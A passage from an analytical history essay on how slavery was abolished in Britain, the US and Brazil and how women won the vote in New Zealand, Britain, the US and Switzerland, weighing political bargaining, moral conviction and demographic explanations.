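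The votes are a less direct measure of this than they seem, because they concerned the terms on which enslaved people would be freed. Figueroa and Fouka count a member as antislavery if he voted at least once for a shorter apprenticeship or a smaller payment to the owners, and a manufacturer might have opposed the payment simply to save taxpayers' money. They test some other motives, including support for free trade, pressure from constituents and fear of unrest at home, and none of these explains the industrialists' votes. But 25 men is a small group, and the data cannot show why manufacturers held the values they did. Josiah Wedgwood, the potter and abolitionist, ran his works autocratically. Sir Robert Peel, the one industrialist who spoke for the slave trade in the debates of 1806 and 1807, had made his fortune from cotton. If most of the new fortunes had depended on slavery, industrial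 growth might have strengthened slavery's defenders, much as the cotton boom did in the American South.

### Sixty years of naval patrols

From 1808 the Royal Navy also tried to stop slave ships at sea, and it later pursued other countries' ships as well as British ones. Kaufmann and Pape describe the campaign as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year between 1808 and 1867. Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid in the late twentieth century, gave 1 per cent of its national income.

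The government paid out very little of this. Ships, courts and diplomacy cost about 0.05 per cent of national income a year, and the payment to slave owners averaged 0.09 per cent. The rest consists of lost trade, lost customs revenue and higher sugar prices. Those losses depend on estimates of how much business Britain would otherwise have done. Voters could not easily have seen them, but the deaths were more visible. Kaufmann and Pape put the deaths at about 5,000, mostly from disease, including soldiers, officials and losses outside the West Africa Squadron. Sullivan, in *Britain’s War Against the Slave Trade*, gives about 2,000, but counts only the squadron's seamen. The campaign also contributed to war scares with the United States in 1841 and Spain in 1853.

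Kaufmann and Pape give much the same explanation for why Britain kept paying as for the ban of 1807: the Dissenters opposed corruption at home, and political parties needed their support. They call such a bargain a "saintly logroll", and they doubt that any society cares enough about foreigners to accept such costs for their sake alone. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) also gives guilt an important role. People signed petitions and gave up slave-grown sugar partly because they thought their own nation was complicit.

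In 1846 Parliament opened the British market to foreign sugar, including sugar that slaves had grown, while the navy was still chasing slave ships. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* recounts that opponents said the measure would entrench slavery abroad, while supporters said it would help the British working class and bring in revenue.

Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan give principle a larger role in *The Long Campaign* (2025). They studied the votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols and found that ideology best explained who supported the patrols, as Marginal Revolution reports. Britain got no direct economic benefit from them, yet at their height, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, they took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet.

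This is compatible with Kaufmann and Pape's findings. Gwee and Tan explain why one member voted for the patrols and another against, while Kaufmann and Pape explain where the principle came from and how it got a majority. A member's belief that Britain must suppress the trade could be sincere and still come from belonging to a movement that was mostly trying to purify England. Lord Palmerston pushed harder for suppression as foreign secretary than almost anyone, and McGregor lists his motives as moral duty, humanitarian feeling and British economic and imperial interests.

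Some of the votes are also hard to interpret. In March 1850 William Hutt moved that Britain give up the treaties that obliged it to keep the squadron off the African coast. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, turned the motion into a vote of confidence in his government. The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained that the House had decided it on a "wholly irrelevant issue", although Hutt and William Gladstone had argued well for withdrawal. Members who voted for the patrols may have done so to keep Russell's government in office.

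A parliamentary committee had already considered the patrols on their merits and had been too pessimistic. Its *Second Report* on the slave trade concluded that no change in the use of force could suppress the traffic, and the committee refused to recommend continuing the patrols. Later in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to pursue slavers, and Brazil passed a law against the trade and enforced it. Brazil was by far the largest market left, and the traffic there soon collapsed. Gwee and Tan think the patrols had achieved only modest success on their own. Over the whole campaign they captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, a small share of a trade that carried over half a million captives a decade. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 per cent of the trade because they include its coercion of Brazil and Cuba. The change in Brazil therefore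 came mostly from British force, which Britain was willing to use because of a moral campaign at home.

### The United States and Brazil

In the United States the cotton boom had made many slaveholders very rich, and by 1860 they owned nearly four million people. Figueroa and Fouka cite research finding that support for slavery in the South declined with the loss of comparative advantage in cotton, but in most of the region that advantage was as strong as ever. Abolitionists had campaigned in the North for thirty years, but few northern voters wanted the federal government to abolish slavery in the South.

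Abraham Lincoln won the presidency that year on a promise to stop slavery spreading to new territories. In response, seven southern states left the Union before he took office. In March 1861 Congress tried to reassure the slave states by approving a constitutional amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment to abolish slavery. If the seceding states had returned on those terms, slavery might have lasted decades longer. They chose independence instead, and the war that followed gave Lincoln powers over slavery that no president had in peacetime.

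Lincoln first tried the British method, offering federal money in 1862 to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would free their slaves gradually. They refused. By then slaves were escaping to the Union armies in large numbers, and officers had to decide whether to send them back to owners who were at war with the United States. The Emancipation Proclamation of 1 January 1863 freed slaves in rebel territory as a military measure. About 180,000 black soldiers served in the Union army. The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery throughout the country in December 1865, after a war that had killed at least 600,000 soldiers. Abolitionists had helped to create a northern public willing to elect Lincoln and later to accept emancipation as a war aim. But they never found a way to persuade the slaveholders, who started the war and lost their slaves because they were defeated.

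Brazil kept slavery longest. Once the supply of captives stopped in 1850, the number of slaves gradually fell. A law of 1871 freed the children of slave mothers, though owners could keep them working until they were 21. In the 1880s abolitionists held public meetings, sued for the freedom of individual slaves and helped others run away, and in 1884 the province of Ceará abolished slavery on its own. Research that Figueroa and Fouka cite shows that a district's votes on emancipation depended on how much it relied on slaves, rather than immigrants, for labour.

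Between 1886 and 1888 thousands of slaves walked off the coffee plantations of São Paulo. The army asked the government not to make soldiers hunt them down. Some planters freed their slaves, hoping they would stay for the harvest, and others brought in Italian workers. On 13 May 1888 Princess Isabel, ruling in her father's absence, signed a law that freed everyone still enslaved, perhaps 700,000 people. Brazil had avoided a civil war over slavery. The slaves had made the system unworkable by leaving, and argument had helped ensure that few people would force them to return. The law gave owners no compensation, and many never forgave the monarchy. Few defended it when the army overthrew it eighteen months later.

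## Women win the vote in New Zealand, Britain and the United States

Men who gave women the vote gave up some of their own political power, since doubling an electorate halves the weight of each vote. British voters could free the slaves of Jamaica in 1833 without any such loss. Politicians who had won their seats under the old rules also could not be certain whom millions of new voters would choose. A legislator might therefore put off women's suffrage for decades even if he believed women had a right to vote, or support it even if he thought the idea absurd, because he expected women to vote for his party.

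### New Zealand, 1893

Bills to give New Zealand women the vote failed in 1878, 1879, 1881 and 1882, according to DigitalNZ's *Women first vote on 28 Nov 1893*. The campaign that succeeded began a few years later, and its main organiser was the Women's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), which began in the United States and fought the sale of alcohol. Temperance gave many women a practical reason to want the vote. A wife whose husband spent his wages on drink had few legal remedies, but if women could vote, they might close the pubs.

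Kate Sheppard led the suffrage work of the Women's Christian Temperance Union, which was mostly collecting petition signatures. NZHistory's *What happened that day?* gives the totals as more than 9,000 in 1891, almost 20,000 in 1892 and nearly 32,000 in 1893. The 1893 total equalled almost a quarter of the colony's adult women of European descent. A smaller share of British men had petitioned against the slave trade in 1792. Support on that scale made it hard to claim that only a few eccentrics wanted the vote.

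The campaign's ties to temperance also turned the wealthy liquor trade against it. The trade expected women to vote for prohibition and circulated its own petitions in the pubs, as Salem Press' *Great Events from History* recounts. The Catholic Church objected too. In 1891 and 1892 the elected lower house passed bills to enfranchise all adult women, but opponents in the more conservative upper house, the Legislative Council, wrecked both with amendments.

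Richard Seddon, premier by 1893, sided with the liquor trade but, as a Liberal, had to pretend to favour women's suffrage. He let the next bill through the lower house because he expected the Council to reject it again. To make sure, he persuaded a new Liberal councillor, Thomas Kelly, to change his vote. DigitalNZ's *Sign a Petition* reports that this so enraged two opposition councillors that they switched sides, and the bill passed by 20 votes to 18.

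The deciding votes came from two men who wanted to punish Seddon. If they had kept opposing the bill, it would have failed, though another might soon have passed, since the lower house had now passed one three years running and South Australia enfranchised women in 1894. Seddon had worried about his own future, but the Liberals won the election that November, the first in which women voted, and he remained premier until he died in 1906.

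### Britain, 1866 to 1928

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, presented a petition for women's suffrage from about 1,500 women in 1866. The next year he proposed replacing "man" with "person" in a bill to extend the vote, and lost by 196 to 73. In the following decades the Commons several times approved women's suffrage in principle, but no government would make it law.

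Party interest explains much of this. Men still had to meet a property qualification, and if women voted on the same terms, most of the new voters would be propertied widows and single women. Many Liberals who accepted women's suffrage in principle expected those women to vote Conservative. Several Conservative leaders expected the same and were friendlier to the idea, but much of their party disliked it or feared it would lead to votes for everyone.

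By the early twentieth century, Britain had two main suffrage campaigns. Millicent Fawcett's National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies petitioned, lobbied and held large, peaceful marches. The Women's Social and Political Union, which Emmeline Pankhurst founded in 1903, turned to breaking windows and later to burning empty buildings. When its members went on hunger strike in prison, the government force-fed them. In 1911 a compromise bill to give a limited number of women the vote won a majority of 167 in the Commons but went no further. A similar bill failed by 14 votes in 1912. Some MPs had turned against it because of the window-breaking. Irish MPs, most of whom had supported the earlier bill, wanted to save parliamentary time for Irish self-government and feared that women's suffrage would break up the Liberal cabinet that had promised self-government.

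Fawcett's organisation then abandoned its neutrality between the parties. After Labour declared that it would accept no franchise bill that excluded women, the organisation raised a fund for Labour candidates, who could take votes from Liberals. The plan was sensible, but war broke out before a general election could test it. In *Militancy shines on the big screen*, the political scientist Dawn Langan Teele (2015) calls the alliance with Labour central to women's inclusion in the 1918 Act. She also complains that films about the militants leave out tens of thousands of other campaigners.

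Both organisations largely suspended their campaigns in August 1914. By 1916 Parliament needed a new electoral law because millions of soldiers and war workers had moved away from home and lost the right to vote. A Speaker's Conference, a committee of members from all parties, recommended including some women, and in June 1917 the Commons agreed by 385 votes to 55. The Act of 1918 gave the vote to almost all men at 21, but to women only at 30, and only if they or their husbands met a modest property qualification. Women would otherwise have outnumbered men on the register. Women got the vote on equal terms with men in 1928.

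A bargain among politicians explains the age limit in the 1918 vote better than the common view that the vote rewarded women's war work. The limit of 30 excluded many of the women who had filled shells in munitions factories. In *Women & the Vote* (2020), Teele argues that conservative parties, when they could no longer avoid reform, agreed to it only on terms that would not badly hurt them, and so preferred to enfranchise older and wealthier women.

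### The United States, 1848 to 1920

American campaigners usually date their movement from a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. Many of them were also abolitionists, and after the Civil War they hoped to win the vote alongside the freed slaves. Abolitionist leaders decided that the two causes would fail if pursued together. The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 put the word "male" into the constitution for the first time, and the Fifteenth, two years later, barred states from denying the vote because of race but not sex.

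The territory of Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869 and Utah followed in 1870, although hardly anyone had campaigned for it in either place. Mormon leaders in Utah may have wanted to show the country that polygamy did not oppress women. Congress took the vote away from Utah's women in 1887 as part of its effort to end polygamy, and Utah restored it when it became a state in 1896. Colorado and Idaho also adopted women's suffrage in the 1890s. Helton notes in *Woman Suffrage in the West* that western women were voting and holding public office decades before the Nineteenth Amendment.

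Elsewhere the campaigners lost for most of forty years. In most states the legislature had to approve an amendment to the state constitution and then put it to the voters, all of them men. *Men, Women, and the Ballot* (Braun and Kvasnicka, 2011) cites a count of 480 campaigns between 1870 and 1910 to get legislatures to hold such a vote. These produced 17 referendums, and the suffragists won two. No state enfranchised women between 1897 and 1909.

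After years in which no state gave women the vote, Washington State did so in 1910 and California followed in 1911. New York voters rejected women's suffrage in 1915 but approved it in 1917. By the end of 1919, 29 of the 48 states had given women some substantial form of the vote, though in many it covered only presidential elections or party primaries. Members of Congress from these states had women among their voters, or at least belonged to a party that needed women's votes for president, so each state victory made a national one easier.

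In September 1918 President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate that the suffrage amendment was vital to winning the war. The Senate voted it down the next day. Congress approved it in June 1919, after the fighting had ended, and three-quarters of the states then had to ratify it. Brookings' *Leaving all to younger hands* records that 35 had done so by March 1920, one short of the number required. The next state to ratify was Tennessee, in August.

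### The opposition, and the women in it

Women led much of the organised campaign against women's suffrage. The novelist Mary Ward helped found the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League in Britain in 1908. In the United States, Josephine Dodge, who had set up nurseries for the children of working mothers, became president of a national anti-suffrage association in 1911. Both thought that women were capable and had a place outside the home. Ward had worked to open Oxford to women and wanted more of them in local government, which ran schools and poor relief. She thought that Parliament, which dealt with the army, the navy and the empire, should answer to the men who had to fight. American opponents also argued that women reformers got a hearing from every party because they belonged to none, and would lose this advantage once they had votes to bargain with.

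Some of the men used cruder arguments. At New York's constitutional convention in 1894, one delegate said that women in political strife "become harsh, hard, and repulsive", and another predicted that women's suffrage would lead to infidelity, divorce and the destruction of the home.

The women who opposed suffrage also said that most women did not want the vote, and in some places they may have been right. In 1895 Massachusetts let women vote in a non-binding referendum on women's suffrage. Only about 23,000 took part, a few per cent of those eligible, and nearly all of them voted yes. That is a much smaller share of women than signed Kate Sheppard's petition in New Zealand, but the result is hard to interpret because anti-suffragists had urged women not to vote.

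Teele thinks class had a lot to do with this. Where inequality was high, the women with the education and money to run a long campaign often cared more about keeping their class in power than about winning the vote. Even committed feminists could hesitate to support suffrage. In 1922 Amanda Labarca, a leading Chilean feminist, wrote to a colleague in Uruguay that women's votes might only strengthen the Catholic conservatives.

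Other opponents had money at stake. Brewers in several American states organised against suffrage for the same reason as New Zealand's publicans, and manufacturers feared that women would vote against child labour. A vigorous campaign could alert all of them. The American leader Carrie Chapman Catt complained that good campaigning seemed only to make the suffragists more likely to lose (Oxford University Press, 2019).

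### What politicians expected to gain

According to Teele's *Forging the Franchise*, elected politicians in most countries fiercely resisted women's suffrage until supporting it seemed electorally prudent. A party that is winning comfortably has no reason to change who votes. A party in a close contest may need new supporters, but it will enfranchise women only if it expects them to favour it on average and has enough power to pass the law. An organised movement can give such a party some evidence of how women will vote and a network to bring them to the polls. Teele tests this argument in Britain, France and the United States. According to the abstract of her chapter *Remember the Ladies*, success in the American states required both a broad coalition of women and competitive conditions in the legislature.

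Her theory explains sudden reversals that would be hard to explain by conviction alone. A legislature can reject suffrage in one session and pass it in the next because an election is coming, as Teele says happened with Quebec's Liberals in 1939. It also explains why conservatives so often passed the reform. Across 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia, she finds that the leaders in office when women got the vote were split almost evenly between left, centre and right. In Chile, conservatives believed that the Church could count on many loyal women voters. In France, anticlerical senators feared such voters and rejected suffrage bills that the lower house had passed, which helped to keep the vote from all women until 1944.

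The even split between left and right could also have arisen because opinion moved in every party. Each would then have had some reformers, and whichever party was in office would have passed the law. Teele offers the theory only for countries where some men already had the vote and women gained it later, about 44 per cent of those that enfranchised women. In another 28 per cent, a colonial power or a foreign conqueror imposed women's suffrage.

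It is also hard to know what politicians expected. *How the Vote Was Won*, a history of the western American campaigns, points out that no one knew how women would vote until they began voting. Mariel Barnes, whose research Teele cites, argues that New Zealand's politicians guessed how women would vote from what they took to be women's natural disposition, rather than learning it from the suffrage movement. Such guesses could still affect how legislators voted, but if Barnes is right, the movement played a smaller part than Teele argues.

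### Movements and changing roles

In *Stirring Up Suffrage Sentiment* (2000), Holly McCammon examined why American suffragists formed state organisations between 1866 and 1914. She credited their resources and the way they framed their arguments more than favourable political conditions. In *How Movements Win* (2001), she and three colleagues followed the states from 1866 to 1919 and estimated what made a state more likely to grant women the vote in a given year. They found that political conditions and what they called gendered opportunities both mattered. As more women entered universities and professions, male legislators became more willing to think of women as people with a place in public life.

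Braun and Kvasnicka object that suffragists' first victories, and for decades their only ones, came in the West, where they were less organised than elsewhere. They cite research showing that suffrage organisations had about as many members in the West as in the South, where the movement did worst. This is a serious problem for any theory in which the larger movement wins, but less of one for Teele, who expects a movement to get little from a legislature that one party always controls, as in the South. Several western states had competitive elections in the 1890s, when the Populists, a new farmers' party, pushed for referendums on women's suffrage.

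Women's changing roles also cannot explain why western states adopted suffrage first, because few women there had paid jobs. Braun and Kvasnicka found weak evidence that, among otherwise similar states, those with more women in paid work adopted suffrage somewhat sooner. The share of girls attending school made no detectable difference.

### A shortage of women

Braun and Kvasnicka have a simpler explanation for the West, which is that men there outnumbered women and so gave up less power by sharing the vote. In 1870 the West had 330 men for every 100 women aged 15 to 49, compared with 126 in the Midwest, 95 in the Northeast and 93 in the South. In 1910 it still had 150. A magazine remarked in 1870 that the Wyoming experiment would prove little because the women there were "but a handful". In November 1917, by contrast, a New Yorker warned in a letter to the *New York Times* that his state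 was about to add 1.7 million untrained voters in the middle of a war.

To test the idea, they used census data on 48 states and territories over five decades, 221 observations in all. They estimated *h*, the chance that a state would adopt women's suffrage in a given decade if it had not already done so, as

*h* = 1 − exp(−exp(*α* + *βX*)).

Here *α* captures nationwide conditions in that decade, *X* stands for the state's characteristics, such as its ratio of men to women, and *β* measures how much they matter. When the equation included only the sex ratio and the decade, one extra man per 100 women was associated with a rate of adoption about 0.7 per cent higher. The figure rose to more than 3 per cent after also allowing for race, immigration, religion, wealth, industry, women's work and region. On that estimate, the difference in the sex ratio between the West and the Midwest in 1910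 would more than triple the rate of adoption.

The size of the effect is doubtful. Only 29 states adopted suffrage in the period, which is few for an equation with as many as 14 variables besides the decade. The estimate also grows nearly fivefold when other variables are added, so it is sensitive to which ones are included. The direction of the effect is better supported. It stayed the same when Braun and Kvasnicka compared each state with itself over time, and when they predicted the ratio of men to women from a state's latitude and its distance from New York, where most immigrants landed. Utah is an exception, since it adopted suffrage very early despite having nearly equal numbers of men and women. New Mexico, the other western state with balanced numbers, was the last in the region to adopt it.

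The data cannot show why the shortage of women mattered. Western men may have felt safe giving the vote to a minority, hoped to attract wives, or needed to please the few women who lived there. The shortage also explains little about New York, where men approved suffrage three days after the letter appeared. The explanation does fit Britain in 1918, where Parliament used an age limit for women to keep men in the majority among voters, as they already were on the frontier.

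### Fathers, husbands and war

Some economists think men came to want rights for women. Braun and Kvasnicka summarise a 2009 theory by Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt, in which a man gains from having power over his own wife but does not want his sons-in-law to have the same power over his daughters. In their theory, giving women more rights also leads families to spend more on educating children. As education became more valuable, men supported reform because their interests as fathers outweighed their interests as husbands.

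Doepke and Tertilt were explaining economic rights, such as property ownership, and their argument does not carry over easily to the vote. Eastern American states gave wives property rights first, while western states led on suffrage. A father may also want to protect his daughter's inheritance without wanting her to vote.

War is another popular explanation, since many countries enfranchised women during or just after the First World War. Oxford University Press's account gives national crises, including wars and nationalist uprisings, more weight than the suffrage movements. Its evidence includes Norway, which had a feeble movement but enfranchised women before the Netherlands, which had a massive one. However, the Netherlands stayed neutral in the war and gave women the vote in 1919, while France lost more than a million men and did not enfranchise women then. Daniel Hicks, cited by Teele,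 found that the statistical link between war and suffrage comes mostly from European countries and the Second World War. War seems to have mattered most where, as in Britain, it forced politicians to rewrite the electoral law when suffragists already had many supporters in Parliament.

*Votes for Women*, a review of the economic research, concludes that no single theory explains women's suffrage in the United States. The theories also explain different things. A shortage of women helps to explain why Wyoming gave women the vote before Massachusetts did, and party competition helps to account for when legislatures acted. Neither explains why women demanded the vote or why so many men eventually found it hard to refuse. Belief mattered to both, but it was seldom enough to make a party act against its own interest.

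### Who still could not vote

New Zealand's 1893 law gave Māori women the vote, which was unusual for its time, but it left out Chinese migrants who had not become British subjects. Women there could not stand for parliament until 1919. Australia gave white women the national vote in 1902 but excluded most Aboriginal people of both sexes.

The largest exclusion was in the American South. The Nineteenth Amendment only barred states from denying the vote on account of sex. Southern states had already driven most black men from the polls with literacy tests, poll taxes and violence, and they now used the same methods against black women. Many white suffragists had made this easier. Some told southern politicians that white women's votes would strengthen white supremacy, and the organisers of a large suffrage parade in Washington in 1913 asked black women to march at the back. Ida B. Wells, a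 journalist who campaigned against lynching, refused and joined the white marchers from Illinois.

Black women in the South also had none of the bargaining power that Teele describes. One party controlled the region, its politicians did not need new voters, and its white supporters wanted to keep black people from voting. Few black women there could vote until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, 45 years after the Nineteenth Amendment took effect.

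## Swiss men vote twice on women's suffrage, 1959 and 1971

In New Zealand and Britain, members of parliament decided whether women could vote, so a bargain between parties or a few changed votes could settle the matter. In Switzerland, women's suffrage required an amendment to the federal constitution, which had to be put to a referendum in which only men could vote. An amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, the states that make up the country. On 1 February 1959, 33.1 per cent of the men who voted said yes to women's suffrage. On 7 February 1971, men voted on the same amendment again, and 65.7 per cent said yes.

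### The first vote

Switzerland was one of the first countries to give all men the vote, in 1848. Studer (2003), in *Universal Suffrage and Direct Democracy*, describes how long its politicians then avoided the question of women's suffrage. In 1919, both houses of parliament asked the government to look into it, soon after a general strike whose leaders had demanded votes for women. The government reported in 1951 that the time had not yet come for women to vote.

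In 1929, suffragists presented a petition with 170,400 women's signatures and 78,800 men's. Parliament supported it but the government did nothing, according to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Women's suffrage in Switzerland*. The men's signatures alone would have been enough to force a national referendum, but the suffragists did not try to call one. They had reason to expect defeat, since men in the cantons had repeatedly voted against women's suffrage. In the city canton of Basel, support rose only from 29 per cent in 1927 to 37 per cent in 1946.

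The government finally proposed a national vote in 1957, when it wanted to make women serve in civil defence. Women's organisations had replied to that plan that there should be no new duties without new rights. Recent polls in Geneva, Basel and Zurich had found that most women wanted the vote, although these were among the most urban parts of the country. Opponents used the fact that women could vote throughout the Soviet bloc as an argument against suffrage. In 1959 only the French-speaking cantons of Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva voted yes. In the mountain cantons of Uri, Schwyz and Obwalden, fewer than 15 per cent of voters voted yes.

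### Cantonal trials and a human rights treaty

A canton could let women vote on its own affairs before the rest of the country did. Carl Hilty, a professor of constitutional law, had suggested in the 1890s that suffragists begin with the cantons. Le News' *Swiss women granted right to vote 50 years ago* (2021) lists the first cantons to give women the vote: Vaud and Neuchâtel in 1959, Geneva in 1960, Basel-Stadt in 1966, and then Basel-Landschaft, Ticino, Valais, Lucerne and Zurich by the end of 1970. Lucerne is the most surprising, because only 21 per cent of its voters had supported women's suffrage in 1959.

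When parliament debated the second referendum, nearly every speaker insisted that voting would not make women less feminine, and several cited the cantons of Vaud, Geneva and Neuchâtel as proof. Studer thinks it hardly matters whether they believed this, since the argument disarmed the opposition. More women also had jobs than in 1959, families were smaller, and by 1971 about a sixth of Swiss women were taking the contraceptive pill.

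The immediate cause of the second vote was the government's plan, in 1968, to join the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation that would have let Switzerland keep excluding women from the vote. The plan embarrassed a country that thought of itself as a model democracy, and it angered women of two generations. That November a young feminist seized the microphone at the suffrage association's anniversary celebration in Zurich and told the guests that they had nothing to celebrate.

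Some of the older campaigners then organised a march on Bern, the capital, in the spring of 1969. The suffrage association refused to take part, and the young radicals withdrew because the organisers had chosen the day before parliament met rather than a day when it was sitting. A large crowd marched anyway. In Studer's account, the pressure led the upper house, the Council of States, to abandon the plan to join the convention with reservations. legalanthology.ch's *The Protection of Political Rights for Woman in the Swiss Cantons* instead credits the Council of Europe, the international organisation behind the convention, which would make the pressure more foreign than domestic. The government had a suffrage amendment ready by December 1969, and both houses approved it unanimously. In the 1971 referendum, a third of the men who voted opposed it.

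### Deaths, new voters and changed minds

Some of the rise in support must have come from cohort replacement, as older men died and younger ones took their place in the electorate. One can work out the most it could have contributed. Suppose that a share *d* of the 1959 electorate had died by 1971, all of them opponents, and that a share *e* of the 1971 electorate was new, all of them supporters. If nobody else changed his mind, support in 1971 would have been

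*e* + (1 − *e*) × *s* / (1 − *d*),

where *s* is support in 1959. Dividing by 1 − *d* allows for the fact that the same supporters make up a larger share of the survivors.

The electoral rolls listed 1,480,555 men in 1959 and 1,654,708 in 1971. Switzerland had roughly 55,000 deaths a year in this period, about half of them male, or some 330,000 male deaths over twelve years. That overstates the deaths of voters, because it includes boys and foreigners, but the error favours cohort replacement. On these figures *d* is 22 per cent. About 1,150,000 of the 1959 voters would have survived, so the other 504,000 men on the 1971 rolls, or 30 per cent, were new. With *s* at 33.1 per cent, the ceiling is about 60 per cent, almost six points below the actual result.

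The assumptions behind that ceiling are unrealistically generous. If supporters and opponents had died at the same rate, support would have reached only 53 per cent, even if every new voter had voted yes. The speed of the change also counts against cohort replacement, which works slowly. Support in Basel had taken 19 years to rise eight points, while national support rose more than thirty points in twelve years.

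Turnout is the weak point in this argument. The calculation treats the men who voted as typical of all those who could have, but turnout fell from 67 per cent in 1959 to 58 per cent in 1971. The number of no votes halved, from 654,939 to 323,882, and some of the earlier opponents may have stayed at home. If enough of them did, and enough earlier abstainers voted yes, the result could have passed 60 per cent without anyone changing his mind, and the totals cannot rule this out. With repeated surveys, a regression could separate the effect of new voters from that of changed minds, but two referendum results do not allow this. Still, a man who voted no in 1959 and did not bother to vote in 1971 had at least come to care less about keeping women from voting.

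### Where opinion moved most

Municipal results show more clearly what changed. Hofstetter (2020), in *Essays on democratisation and incumbency effects*, studied eight cantons where men voted on cantonal women's suffrage between 1966 and 1971 and the margin was 3 per cent or less. By the 1971 national vote, four had let women vote locally and four had not. Because the cantonal results were so close, she treats the difference between the two groups as nearly random and compares how much support for women's suffrage changed in their municipalities between 1959 and 1971.

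Between 1959 and 1971, support for national suffrage grew more where women could already vote locally. The difference came from municipalities where most men had voted no in 1959. Support had less room to grow in places that were already in favour, so Hofstetter also compared only municipalities with 30 to 60 per cent support in 1959 and found the same pattern.

She could not establish why it happened. Women's votes moved local politics somewhat to the right, but she found only weak signs that this made men more supportive, and changes in public spending, women's employment and marriage rates did not explain it either. Perhaps men saw women vote and noticed that nothing terrible followed. Slotwinski and Stutzer (2022) offer some support for this, finding that early exposure to women's suffrage affected what Swiss men thought about women's roles. But eight cantons is a small sample, and none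 of those that approved women's suffrage had done so more than five years before the national vote. A successful local campaign may also have persuaded some men before any woman cast a vote.

In *How Vatican II influenced female enfranchisement*, Koukal (2017) used Swiss voting records from 1919 to 1984 and found that support for women's suffrage rose in Catholic municipalities, relative to Protestant ones, after the Second Vatican Council. At the Council, held from 1962 to 1965, the world's Catholic bishops reconsidered much of the Church's teaching and practice. In largely Catholic Uri, support rose from under 15 per cent in 1959 to 36 per cent in 1971.

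The council in Rome was a convened deliberation, but Swiss women's suffrage was not its purpose. If Koukal is right, it nevertheless helped speed up a change that nobody was directing. However, Catholics had started from a lower level of support and may have been catching up anyway. Swiss Catholic women's organisations had also joined the suffrage campaign in 1957, five years before the council opened.

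### Appenzell Innerrhoden

The Library of Congress' *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021) explains that the 1971 amendment gave women the vote in federal matters but left cantonal and municipal voting to the cantons. Most of the remaining cantons followed within two years, but two small half-cantons, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden, held out. Men there voted by raising their hands at an annual open-air assembly, so anyone who favoured women's suffrage had to show it in front of his neighbours.

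In 1984 the men of Ausserrhoden even rejected a proposal to let women take part in a single ballot on women's suffrage (Faessler, 1985). They narrowly approved women's suffrage in April 1989. That left only Innerrhoden, where fewer than 29 per cent had supported it in 1971, according to Le News' *Swiss fact some Swiss women had to wait until 1991 to vote* (2017).

Appenzell Innerrhoden does not fit well with the idea that men come to support women's suffrage once they see women vote. Women gained the vote in the canton's school and parish communities between 1968 and 1971, according to *Das Frauenstimmrecht in Appenzell Innerrhoden* (Mock, 1988), but the men refused to extend it further for two decades. Maria Vitti, a hairdresser there, said in Swissinfo's *Appenzell Inner Rhodes* that the men had not meant to spite women and only "wanted to hold onto their traditions".

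In 1989 Theresa Rohner, a resident of Appenzell Innerrhoden, took the canton to the Federal Court. *Standeskommission Protokolle und Akten 1989*, which contains the cantonal government's minutes, shows that ministers discussed holding another vote partly because it might stop her case or persuade the judges to take their time. The men voted in 1990 and again refused. On 26 November the cantonal parliament unanimously urged them to accept a new proposal, but the court ruled in favor of women's suffrage the next day, which made that vote unnecessary.

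Swiss courts had rejected women's claims since 1887, when the lawyer Emilie Kempin-Spyri argued that the constitution's equality clause already covered women, usually on the ground that the men who wrote the constitution plainly meant men. But in 1981 Switzerland had added an article on the equal rights of men and women. Innerrhoden relied on the 1971 amendment's exception for cantonal voting. The court held that this exception did not override the later article, and that nine years had been long enough for the canton to comply. It left the cantonal constitution standing and read its words for "citizens" as including women.

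The ruling against the men of Innerrhoden depended on the earlier referendum because it applied the equality article, which women had helped to approve after ten years in the national electorate. In 1991 women attended the open-air assembly for the first time and, according to the Canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, joined the men in voting down a proposal to abolish it.

### Did direct democracy cause the delay?

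Germany gave women the vote 53 years before Switzerland did, and France 27 years before. Most political scientists who have studied the delay blame direct democracy. The feminist writer Iris von Roten did too, writing in 1959 that it gave opponents an unmatched legal weapon. Liechtenstein, the last country in Europe to give women the vote, also put the question to its men, who rejected the change in 1971 and 1973. They approved it in 1984 with only 51 per cent in favour, although both main parties had long supported it.

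The historian Yvonne Voegeli, whose work Studer discusses, thinks politicians deserve as much blame as voters for the delay. Before the Second World War, cantonal and municipal voters considered only eight proposals for women's suffrage, while governments and parliaments stopped another twelve. Men rejected it nationally only once, in 1959, and no national vote had been held in the 111 years before that. But politicians and suffragists could both see how the cantonal votes went, and the expectation of losing a referendum can delay a reform even if the referendum is never held.

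*Explaining a Paradox of Democracy* (2017), a study of Swiss men's votes on women's suffrage, concludes that strong local direct democracy makes men more willing to enfranchise women but also means they give up more power by doing so. A man who helps to set his village's taxes in person has more power to share than one who elects a representative every few years. Which effect is stronger depends on the conditions of the vote.

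Studer puts most weight on national pride. The Swiss believed they had the oldest and fullest democracy in Europe, so they saw little in it to improve and no reason to copy foreigners. Switzerland also did not go through a collapse like those in Germany and Austria, where new governments then gave women the vote. Its institutions had worked without a break since 1848, and no party needed women's support to make a new regime legitimate.

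Long experience of democracy therefore did little to correct the mistake of excluding women. The people with most to gain from a change could not vote on it, and the system's success made this defect harder to see. A woman who was 20 when parliament took up the question in 1919 was 72 when she could first vote in a national election. The Swiss result is still better evidence of a change in public opinion than New Zealand's, where the outcome depended on two angry councillors. Hundreds of thousands of Swiss men voted to halve the weight of their own votes, and most of them had no seat to win or party to save.

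The political scientist Marc Bühlmann defends the system in Horizons' *Democratic participation doesn't always promote equality* (2026), arguing that repeated votes force politicians, the press and the public to keep discussing who is left out. His current example is the roughly two million people in Switzerland who have no Swiss passport. Campaigners want a national vote on making naturalisation a right, a vote he expects them to lose.

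## American opinion on same-sex marriage: new generations and changed minds

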